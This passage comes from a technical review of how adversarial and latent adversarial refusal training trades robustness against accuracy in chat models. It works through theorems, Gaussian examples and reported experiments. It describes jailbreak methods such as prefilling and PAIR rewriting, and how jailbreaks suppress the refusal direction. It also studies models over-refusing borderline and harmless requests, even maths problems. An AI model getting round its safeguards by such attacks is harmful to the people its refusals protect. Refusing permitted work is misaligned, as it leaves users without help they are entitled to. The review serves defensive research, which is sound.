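If the clean error is at most $\delta$, this is largest when the classifier makes all its clean mistakes on examples with a wrong first feature, so that $u=0$ and $v=\delta/(1-p)$. This gives the theorem:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is $19\times 0.01$, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean examples is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature reaches the 95% limit.

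The conflict is therefore severe if a classifier must keep 99% clean accuracy, but giving up about five points avoids it. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a standard linear classifier ends up at these extremes. It gets over 99% of clean examples and under 1% of attacked ones right after ordinary training, and a share $p$ of both right after adversarial training. Forecasting a loss from this theorem would require knowing the error rate $1-p$ of the features that survive the attack.

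The theorem's 19% bound doesn't carry over as it stands to latent adversarial training on the residual stream. The theorem limits the change to each feature separately, while Sheshadri and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and which features count as robust depends on how the perturbation is measured. Shifting all the weak features takes a perturbation of Euclidean length $2\eta\sqrt d=6$, but flipping the first feature from +1 to −1 takes only 2. Against an adversary with a Euclidean limit, the "weak" features are therefore together more robust than the first.

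Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% at a radius of 2/255 of the pixel range, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. These losses fit the theorem, but imperfect training could also produce them. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, adversarial training with a small Euclidean radius raised clean accuracy from 99.3% to 99.4%.

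### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of an attacked classifier into two groups:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can push across its decision boundary.

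Their example of a conflict is even simpler than that of Tsipras and colleagues. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$, so every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a switch. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but an adversary can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but an adversary cannot change its answer, so its robust error is also one half. The equivalent for a chat model would be refusing every request.

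Their training method, TRADES, minimises a quantity with one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb E\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, whose sign is the predicted label, and $\phi$ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The second term is large if a perturbation changes the prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on robustness. In the example with the switching labels, a very large $\lambda$ gives the accurate classifier, and a very small $\lambda$ gives the one that always predicts "positive".

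Refusal errors can be split in roughly the same way. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, the original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 8.6% of plain harmful requests. With prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of the model's answer, this rose to 48.8%. The difference of about 40 points represents requests that the model handled correctly until it was attacked. Plain refusal training reduced the two rates to 0% and 13.5%, and LAT reduced them to 0% and 6.8%. The comparison is loose because prefilling is not a perturbation of limited size, but it shows that both kinds of error can decrease together. The equation of Zhang and colleagues holds for every classifier, so it does not by itself imply a conflict. There is a conflict only if reducing the boundary error beyond some point forces the natural error up.

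In refusal training, the two kinds of error also mostly occur on different prompts. The developer wants to reduce boundary error on harmful requests, while users would notice natural error on harmless ones.

### The Gaussian case

A model with normal distributions makes it possible to calculate the conflict for an attack of limited Euclidean length. Suppose that activations at some layer have mean $\mu$ for harmful prompts and $-\mu$ for harmless ones, after subtracting the midpoint. Both classes vary around their means with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and both are equally common. A linear rule with weights $w$ refuses whenever $w^\top h>0$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ can change $w^\top h$ by at most $\epsilon\|w\|$, so

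$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\epsilon\|w\|}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The weights with the highest clean accuracy are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, a classical result for which *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof. They put a lot of weight on features with little noise, even if the two classes differ only slightly there. The most robust rule has the weights

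$$w_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\tau\text{ solves}\quad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\|=\epsilon$$

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this rule as a step towards results about transformers and credits closely related versions to papers from 2019 and 2020. The rule is optimal among all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\|\mu\|$. The number $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack radius. Adding $\tau$ to every variance treats each feature as noisier than it is. A feature with almost no noise then loses most of its advantage, because the adversary can shift it just as far as any other.

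Suppose two features have variances 1 and 0.04, so $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.04)$, and $\mu=(1,\,0.4)$. The standard weights are $(1,10)$, so the second feature dominates. This rule classifies 98.7% of clean examples correctly but only 49.6% of examples attacked at a radius of 0.5, slightly worse than guessing. At this radius, $\tau$ is about 0.505 and the robust weights are roughly $(0.66,\,0.73)$. The robust rule classifies 92.0% of clean examples and 75.2% of attacked ones correctly, a loss of 6.7 points of clean accuracy and a gain of almost 26 points under attack.

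Repeating the calculation for other radii shows how unevenly the cost grows:

| Radius | $\tau$ | Robust rule, clean (%) | Robust rule, attacked (%) | Standard rule, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.062 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 92.0 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.78 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 12.8 |

The drop in clean accuracy grows from 0.8 points at radius 0.25 to 6.7 points at radius 0.5. A developer who measured the drop at a small radius and extrapolated linearly would badly underestimate it at larger radii.

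The loss of clean accuracy also has an upper limit. When $\tau$ is very large, $\Sigma$ hardly matters and the weights point in the direction of $\mu$. In the example, that rule classifies 87.6% of clean examples correctly, so no radius below $\|\mu\|$ can lower clean accuracy by more than about 11 points. For a language model, $\mu$ points along the refusal direction, since both come from the difference between the class means. Under the assumptions of this model, a developer could therefore find the limit without any adversarial training, by classifying clean activations once with $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and once with the refusal direction, and comparing the accuracies.

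There is no conflict if $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which means that multiplying $\mu$ by $\Sigma$ changes its length but not its direction. If $\Sigma\mu=c\mu$ for some number $c$, then

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu=\frac{1}{c+\tau}\,\mu$$

which points the same way for every $\tau$. The best clean rule is then also the best robust rule. Kumano proves that the clean loss is exactly zero in this case and strictly positive in every other case with a nonzero radius. For instance, if $\mu$ is $(1,0)$ instead of $(1,\,0.4)$, both rules look only at the first feature. They get 84.1% of clean examples right and 69.1% of attacked ones at radius 0.5. The attack still does damage, but defending against it costs no clean accuracy.

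This calculation assumes that the adversary can attack both classes, but latent adversarial training perturbs only harmful prompts. The best rule against a one-sided attack is the best rule against a two-sided attack with half the radius, except that its threshold is shifted towards the harmless class, so it refuses more prompts. In the example with $\mu=(1,0)$ and a one-sided radius of 0.5, the best rule wrongly refuses 22.7% of harmless prompts instead of 15.9%. It also misses fewer harmful prompts when nobody attacks, 10.6% instead of 15.9%, so average clean accuracy falls by less than a point. Over-refusal can thus rise by seven points even where the eigenvector condition holds, and a developer who looked only at average accuracy would hardly notice.

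### Classes that are far apart

The theorems so far concern classes that overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) argues that real image classes do not overlap, so accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. The paper calls a dataset $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier can then assign each input to the class with the nearest member. After a perturbation of size $r$, an example is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ away from every other class, so apart from ties, this classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to radius $r$.

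They measured the distances in four image datasets, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, and compared them with the radii researchers normally use. Distance here means the largest difference in any single pixel value. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs into a few broad classes.

| Dataset | Radius | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio | Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) |
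|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 | 95.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 | 93.8 | 83.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 | 93.5 | 90.3 |

All four ratios are above two, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists on these images. But the ratio poorly predicts how much accuracy adversarial training loses. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same ratio, yet accuracy didn't fall on MNIST and fell ten points on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet has by far the largest ratio, and its accuracy still fell three points. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to poor generalisation from finite training sets. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even on separated data, the number of examples needed for a robust linear classifier can grow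 with the dimension.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem covers every input that could occur, while the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. In high dimensions, though, almost any sample looks separated. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the adversary needs a radius of only 0.06, but noise alone makes any two examples differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, even among tens of thousands of examples. This sample would pass the separation test with a ratio of over 60, although the conflict is provably unavoidable. Activations with thousands of dimensions could pass for the same reason. A sensible control would be to shuffle the harmful and harmless labels and measure again. If the shuffled classes are about as far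 apart as the real ones, the test has measured only the distance between individual prompts.

### Data with few underlying dimensions

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, describe another way for the conflict to disappear. They assume that each input comes from a short list of $k$ hidden numbers $z$, which a matrix $W$ spreads over a much larger number $d$ of observed features. In the simplest version,

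$$x=Wz,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\,I_k)$$

The adversary perturbs $x$, not $z$. For attacks of limited Euclidean length, the gap between clean and robust error of the most accurate classifier goes to zero as $d$ grows, provided that

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\to 0$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any direction of the hidden space. If each observed feature has variance 1 and $W$ stretches all directions equally, this factor is $\sqrt{d/k}$. With 10 hidden numbers and 4,000 features, it is 20. An attack of length 1 then does no more harm than an attack of length 1/20 on the hidden numbers themselves.

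The benefit depends on many features carrying the same information and on the classifier using that redundancy. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that a classifier that uses only one of the observed features stays vulnerable however large $d$ becomes. They also cite estimates that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary along only about 35 underlying dimensions. Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points despite this structure, which is another reason for caution.

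### Are harmful and harmless activations far enough apart?

Applying these results requires comparing the distance between harmful and harmless activations with the training radius, at the same layer and in the same units. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Several papers measure something close to it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) trains linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It finds that the early attention layers make the two groups easier to separate. Its score is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher probe score than a random harmless one. The AUC would be the same if all the distances were a thousand times smaller, so it gives no information about the perturbation radius a probe could withstand. *COSMIC* (2025) compares the angles between harmful and harmless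 activations, which also ignore length. It finds that the similarity varies strongly from layer to layer and is abnormally high throughout some models, such as Gemma 2 27B. LAT usually perturbs several layers at once, so the separation condition could hold at one of them and fail at another.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides the length of the refusal direction by the average length of the activations at the same layer, because activations grow as they pass through the model. The training radius often doesn't grow with them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison method, sets the same Euclidean radius of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Relative to the activations, this allows a much stronger attack at the embeddings than at layer 24.

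The size of the actual attack may also differ from the stated limit of 6.0. In that paper, the search takes 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes every number by about 0.001, as it would with the common optimiser Adam, a vector of 4,096 numbers can move by only about 1.0. But the attack perturbs many tokens, and later layers can combine the effects. If 25 tokens each move by 1.0, the total length is 5. A useful comparison would record how far the perturbations moved and measure the class distance over the same tokens.

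Counting prompts would also be better than looking for the closest pair. For a linear probe, the share of harmful prompts that lie on the correct side of its boundary by more than $\epsilon$ is exactly the probe's robust accuracy on them. Measuring this share needs no more data than an AUC, and large distances between individual prompts would not distort it. A low share would not prove a conflict, however, because the rest of the network is nonlinear and may separate the classes better than the probe does. For methods that search for several perturbations at once, as *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* does, measuring the gap along the refusal direction alone would not be enough.

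For ReFAT, the Gaussian model predicts a conflict without any measurement, because subtracting the refusal direction removes the entire gap between the two class means. Attacked harmful prompts would then have the same distribution as harmless ones, and no rule could tell them apart better than by guessing. A ReFAT model that refuses under this attack and still answers harmless requests must be using information that the Gaussian model leaves out. That information might come from the early layers, which ReFAT doesn't perturb, or from differences between the classes other than their means, so the single-layer Gaussian model is probably too pessimistic.

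Separation also requires every prompt to have a definite label. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) proves a bound for cases where labels are uncertain. If two independently drawn labels for the same input disagree with probability $q$, the clean error and robust error of any classifier add up to at least $q$. For example, if two reasonable people would disagree about one borderline prompt in five, even the best possible model's errors would add up to at least 20% on such prompts. This bound limits both kinds of accuracy, but it is not by itself a reason to expect that improving one will harm the other.

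### Is the refusal direction an eigenvector?

No published measurement seems to answer this either, although researchers already compute most of what is needed. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful one and studies the covariance of the resulting vectors, which is the same as the covariance of the harmful class. The paper uses it to examine how many directions refusal effectively occupies, and finds that training on more varied refusal openings can increase that number. The remaining step would be to compare the covariance with the refusal direction.

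We can test for a conflict by multiplying the refusal direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ and checking whether the result points the same way. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ instead is less informative and can miss a conflict. In the two-feature example, where robustness lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, the cosine between $\Sigma\mu$ and $\mu$ is 0.93, which suggests near-perfect agreement, while the cosine between $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ and $\mu$ is only 0.46. The conflict comes from low-variance features, and multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks their contribution to almost nothing.

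*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this comparison for model activations in general. It notes that the two directions agree if both classes have the same covariance and vary equally in every direction. Real activations are unlikely to be so uniform. The directions also agree under a weaker condition, that the refusal direction is an eigenvector of the shared covariance, but there is no particular reason to expect that either. A few low-variance features that help distinguish harmful from harmless prompts would be enough to violate this condition.

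$\Sigma^{-1}$ is difficult to estimate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses 256 pairs of prompts to find the refusal direction. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, so few prompts leave most directions with no measured variation, and the inverse doesn't exist. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, but this turns $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ into $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, which is the robust rule itself. If the constant is too large, the clean and robust directions will agree only because of the constant. To avoid this, one could use many thousands of prompts and choose the constant by accuracy on new ones.

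The two classes may also be the wrong ones. *HARC* (2026) extracts one direction for whether the model recognises a request as harmful and another for whether it refuses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. The conflict could exist for only one of the two, recognising harm or refusing. LAT trains the model's answers, so refusal is the more relevant label, but a mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts mixes refusal with recognising harm.

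The evidence for low-dimensional structure is somewhat better. In the Llama 2 7B experiment by Abbas and colleagues, two directions accounted for over half the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, both before and after LAT. This looks like the kind of structure Javanmard and Mehrabi have in mind. However, their condition concerns the strength of the signal relative to the radius, and having few directions doesn't guarantee a strong signal. ReFAT again violates the condition, because its perturbation is as long as the signal it removes.

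Without direct measurements, a forecaster can make a quick first estimate of the unavoidable loss by comparing how well the two linear rules from the Gaussian case classify new prompts. If they perform almost equally well, changing the direction of the boundary should reduce accuracy only slightly at that layer, and any large increase in over-refusal must have another cause, such as a shifted threshold or poor training. The forecaster shouldn't assume that the unavoidable loss is zero, or treat the losses reported for image classifiers as evidence of its size.

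### Why the theorems don't cover arithmetic

All of these theorems compare clean and robust performance on the same label. For refusal, they concern whether the model correctly sorts prompts into harmful and harmless. They place no upper or lower limit on how well it does other tasks, such as adding two numbers.

One way to see this is to imagine a developer who leaves the chat model unchanged and puts a robust filter in front of it. The theorems may force the filter to make mistakes, but the model behind it can do arithmetic as well as ever. If the filter wrongly blocks a share $q$ of arithmetic questions, chosen without regard to their difficulty, then

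$$A_{\text{after}}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{before}}$$

And $q$ could be almost zero even if the filter misclassified 10% of prompts overall, because its mistakes would tend to be on requests that resemble harmful ones, and arithmetic problems rarely do. The theorems therefore don't imply any minimum loss on arithmetic.

Theorems about refusal don't limit how much capability the model can lose either. Training could damage the weights that the model uses for arithmetic and leave its refusals perfect, and these theorems wouldn't cover that damage. This is possible because latent adversarial training, unlike adding a separate filter, changes weights that the model uses for both harmful and harmless prompts.

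Bahmani's bound is the most general of these results, and it has the same limitation. It holds for nonlinear classifiers and for any distribution of the data. If an attack of size $\epsilon$ can change the model's prediction on a given input, the model must be wrong on that input either before or after the attack, for any fixed label. Adding this up over all inputs gives

$$R(f)+R_\epsilon(f)\;\ge\;\Pr\big[\text{an attack of size }\epsilon\text{ can change the prediction}\big]$$

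where $R$ is the clean error and $R_\epsilon$ the robust error. One could apply this to arithmetic by treating the correct sum as the label and attacking the model while it calculates. But latent adversarial training doesn't ask for robustness on arithmetic prompts, so a high value of $R_\epsilon$ there would be no failure of the method, and the bound would not force $R$ to rise.

The measurements on Llama 3 8B fit this separation. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, CAT made the model refuse much more often on XSTest but left its MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT model lost some MMLU accuracy but still answered nearly all the harmless requests in their evaluation. A theorem about the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts could not have predicted that MMLU loss.

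## Checking whether refusal spreads to harmless requests

The theorems so far assume that a perturbation doesn't change the right answer. This is reasonable when the radius is small, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But if the radius is large, the altered input may belong to another class, and adversarial training then teaches the model to ignore a difference that matters. A chat model trained this way would refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

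### Robust to changes that matter

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named this error excessive invariance. They replaced the visible content of photographs without changing a network's scores for any of the 1,000 classes. Their networks had only ordinary training. They attribute the error to the standard loss, which doesn't push a network to use all the relevant features if a few already predict the label.

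Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that adversarial training makes this worse. Their argument compares the training radius with the distance to the nearest input of another class:

$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of $x$, $\mathcal O$ is the label that people would give an input, and $\bot$ marks inputs that people can't label. If training keeps the prediction constant within a radius larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the model must misclassify at least one input that people recognise as something else.

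A model trained with a smaller radius may still fail on large changes that don't affect the label. For example, moving a digit a few pixels to the side doesn't change its label, but it can change the pixels more than turning a 3 into a 5. A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself, because it would let us label any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

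They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 handwritten digits, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved each pixel of the original towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. The program changed the labels of 21% of the digits at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4, and the alterations made by hand changed 88% at 0.4.

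On the images that the program had successfully changed at 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Another network provably classifies 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

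These results also support the doubts about Yang and colleagues' separation test. Even the closest MNIST images of different digits differ by 0.737 in some pixel, yet changing each pixel by at most 0.4 can turn one digit into another. This is possible because the dataset contains only a small fraction of the images that people can read as digits.

### Features that are too robust

An excessively invariant network can still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial task in which one feature, $x_1=\pm\tfrac12$, fully determines the true label. A second feature, $x_2=\pm1$, is almost unrelated to the label outside the dataset but nearly always agrees with it inside, because the dataset's creators left out unusual cases. An adversary with a radius of 0.99 can reverse the sign of $x_1$ but not of $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore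 looks accurate and robust on this dataset, but fails when the two features disagree.

In refusal training, the topic of a request could correspond to $x_2$. If the harmful examples are about weapons and hacking and the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the topic predicts the label. A perturbation that hides the harmful intent may leave the topic recognisable, so training would reward the model for refusing every request on that topic.

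In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to the text version of the digit experiment, although they used refusal training without perturbations. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful training prompt, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet, for example, became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these edited prompts before training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%, and 45% after GPT-4o had reworded the prompts to be much less like the originals.

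The model was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, from which someone had already removed most refusals, so it had to relearn which requests to refuse from a narrow dataset. An ordinary chat model may overgeneralise less. Still, the experiment shows that refusal can spread to harmless requests without any perturbation. Running the same test on a model after LAT would show how much the perturbation adds, but there seem to be no published results. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) studies both kinds of error in language models, which it calls "fickle" and "obstinate", and proposes a training method to reduce them together.

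### From pixels to activations

Latent adversarial training doesn't alter the text of a harmful prompt, so "refuse" remains the right answer to it. But the layers after the perturbation see only activations. Suppose a harmful and a harmless prompt have activations no more than $\epsilon$ apart:

$$\|f(x_{\text{harmful}})-f(x_{\text{harmless}})\|\le\epsilon$$

The attack can then choose $\delta=f(x_{\text{harmless}})-f(x_{\text{harmful}})$, which gives the later layers exactly the activations that the harmless prompt would produce. Training teaches these layers to refuse on that input, but they should answer when the same activations come from the harmless prompt itself. They can't do both, so either robustness or compliance has to suffer, unless training changes $f$ and moves the two prompts' activations apart.

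In a real transformer, the argument applies less strictly when the perturbation comes after the early layers, because the answer's tokens also pass through those layers and can attend to the prompt's unperturbed activations there. CAT perturbs the embeddings, so there are no earlier activations to attend to. The argument should therefore apply most strictly to CAT.

ReFAT creates this situation deliberately, but only along the refusal direction, so the rest of the activation still describes the original request. A conflict should therefore arise mainly for harmless prompts that differ from harmful ones only along that direction, such as the question about killing a process, and not for questions about cake recipes.

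Hu and colleagues used an infinite radius to have one less setting to tune, so the radius exceeded $\epsilon^*$ for every prompt. Taken literally, the theory would predict that the model refuses everything, but it didn't. The limited number of search steps kept the perturbations finite, so a theorem stated in terms of $\epsilon$ can't be used here until someone records how long they were. Removing the radius from the theory doesn't help either. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, an unlimited perturbation can turn any input into any other, so every ordinary mistake would count as excessive invariance.

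Under the standard of output safety that Hu and colleagues describe, a chat model that refuses everything in the neighbourhood of a harmful prompt makes no error, even if some of the prompts there are harmless. This differs from image classification, where labelling an altered image of a 5 as a 3 is an error. Only the retain loss can penalise refusing these harmless prompts, and only if the harmless training data include similar ones. The objective therefore permits over-refusal near the boundary, even when training works as intended.

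### A one-dimensional example

This example and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of these papers. Suppose a single number inside the model determines whether it refuses. The number is normally distributed around −3 for harmless prompts and around +3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the best rule is to refuse whenever the number is above zero. Under this rule, the model wrongly refuses 0.13% of harmless prompts.

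Now let an adversary lower the number by up to $\epsilon$, but only for harmful prompts. In the worst case, the centre of the harmful prompts moves to $3-\epsilon$. The best threshold $t$ lies halfway between the two centres:

$$t=\frac{-3+(3-\epsilon)}{2}=-\frac{\epsilon}{2},\qquad\text{over-refusal}=1-\Phi\!\left(3-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)$$

By symmetry, the share of attacked harmful prompts that the model answers equals the over-refusal rate. The table also includes borderline harmless prompts, which are centred on −1 and are too rare to affect the best threshold.

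| Radius | Best threshold | Ordinary harmless prompts refused (%) | Borderline harmless prompts refused (%) | Attacked harmful prompts answered if the threshold stays at 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 15.9 | 0.13 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 30.9 | 2.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 6 | −3 | 50.0 | 97.7 | 99.9 |

At a radius of 2, moving the threshold cuts successful attacks from 15.9% to 2.3%. The model then refuses only 2.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, but half of the borderline prompts. At a radius of 6, the attacked harmful prompts look exactly like harmless ones, and beyond that no threshold does better than refusing everything or answering everything.

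Based on the example, over-refusal should appear first on borderline prompts and spread to ordinary ones only at larger radii. The model's knowledge should stay intact, since the number determines only whether the model answers.

### Comparing the prediction with experiments

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. They measured refusals on 130 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench, MMLU scores, and robustness to several attacks. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, in percent. PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works.

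| Training | OR-Bench prompts refused | MMLU | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| Refusal training | 18.6 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Untargeted LAT | 37.2 | 63.0 | 39.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 44.6 | 62.2 | 11.3 |
| ReFAT | 29.2 | 62.4 | 23.9 |

As predicted, models trained with all three latent methods refused far more borderline prompts, while their MMLU scores changed by less than half a point. If refusal training is a fair baseline, the perturbation accounts for 11 to 26 points of over-refusal. With 130 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the increases from LAT are clearly real, but ReFAT's 11-point increase over refusal training is less certain. In plots of the activations, borderline prompts lay among the harmless ones before adversarial training and about midway between the harmless and harmful ones afterwards.

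The results for other models fit less well. With ReFAT, Mistral 7B refused 45.7% of the prompts, Gemma 7B 23.8% and Qwen2 7B 31.0%. Refusal training without perturbations gave almost the same rates: 49.2%, 23.1% and 30.2%. This is unsurprising on Qwen2, where ReFAT hardly improved robustness. On Gemma, however, the paper's adaptive attack succeeded 3.8% of the time after ReFAT, compared with 18.2% after refusal training. Over-refusal barely rose, so the conflict evidently doesn't arise in every model.

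A modest shift in the threshold could also explain why the LAT version of Llama 3 8B did so well on one test of harmless requests and so badly on another. If XSTest prompts have a standard deviation of 1 on the example's scale, the compliance rates reported by Hu and colleagues (66.0% before training and 44.4% after) imply that the prompts have a mean of −0.41 and that the threshold moved to −0.55. At this threshold, the model would refuse 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with the 0.2% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured.

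This fit is only suggestive, because XSTest scores vary so much between papers. Yu and colleagues report that the same LAT model answered 98.0% of 100 XSTest prompts, and the untouched model 97.2%. Their scores came from three models built to judge whether an answer is harmful, which may be bad at recognising refusals of harmless prompts. Comparisons within one paper, like those of Yi and colleagues, are more reliable.

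Refusal should also spread further when the harmful training prompts lie closer to the harmless ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, give some evidence for this without using perturbations. They sampled 64 answers from Llama 3 8B to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and ranked the prompts by how often the model complied. Presumably, the prompts it complied with most often are the hardest for it to distinguish from harmless ones. The researchers then trained one model on the half of the usable prompts with the highest compliance rates and another on a random half. Both training sets also included harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The first model refused 49.0% of new harmless prompts in this style, compared with 30.0% for the second. Its attack success rate was also lower, at 5.1% against 7.9%.

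Two findings don't fit the one-dimensional picture. First, Xue and colleagues' Llama model refused 96% of GSM8K's school maths problems after refusal training with about 22,000 generic harmless examples. Maths problems are far from the boundary, so refusal can spread much further than the example suggests, at least in a model that starts with hardly any refusals. A lower score on a written maths test may therefore reflect refusals rather than worse arithmetic. Second, MMLU-Pro scores fell in the prompt-injection experiments of *SecPO*. That training didn't teach refusal, so a moving threshold can't explain the fall.

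### Perturbations that match no real prompt

Training a model to refuse on perturbed activations conflicts with answering harmless requests only if real harmless prompts produce similar activations. Many perturbed activations probably match no prompt. Those that match none correspond to the unlabelable inputs $\bot$ in Tramèr and colleagues' definition, and the model can refuse on them without affecting any user.

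A targeted attack searches for a state in which one particular harmful answer is likely, and a harmless prompt, such as a request for a cake recipe, wouldn't produce such a state. The nearest state that does make the answer likely may well be one in which the model still represents the harmful request but not the need to refuse it.

Real jailbreaks do reach states in which the activation along the refusal direction looks like that of a harmless request. Yu and colleagues took successful jailbreak prompts and reset this activation to its usual value for harmful requests, which made the attacks fail almost completely. So real prompts occupy some of the region that ReFAT trains on. These prompts are harmful, so refusing them is correct, but borderline harmless prompts could lie there too.

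One could check this by saving the perturbed activations during training and measuring how far each is from the nearest activation of a real harmless prompt. If they are much further away than harmless prompts' activations usually are from each other, training the model to refuse on them conflicts little with answering harmless prompts. The sample of harmless prompts would need to include many borderline ones, since their activations are likely to be the nearest.

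### Adding borderline harmless prompts to the training data

Developers can also include borderline harmless prompts in the retain data. In the one-dimensional example, this could only move the threshold back, so any increase in compliance with harmless prompts would also let more harmful requests through. But if the activations contain other information that separates these prompts from harmful ones, the model might learn to use it, and the same increase would let fewer harmful requests through.

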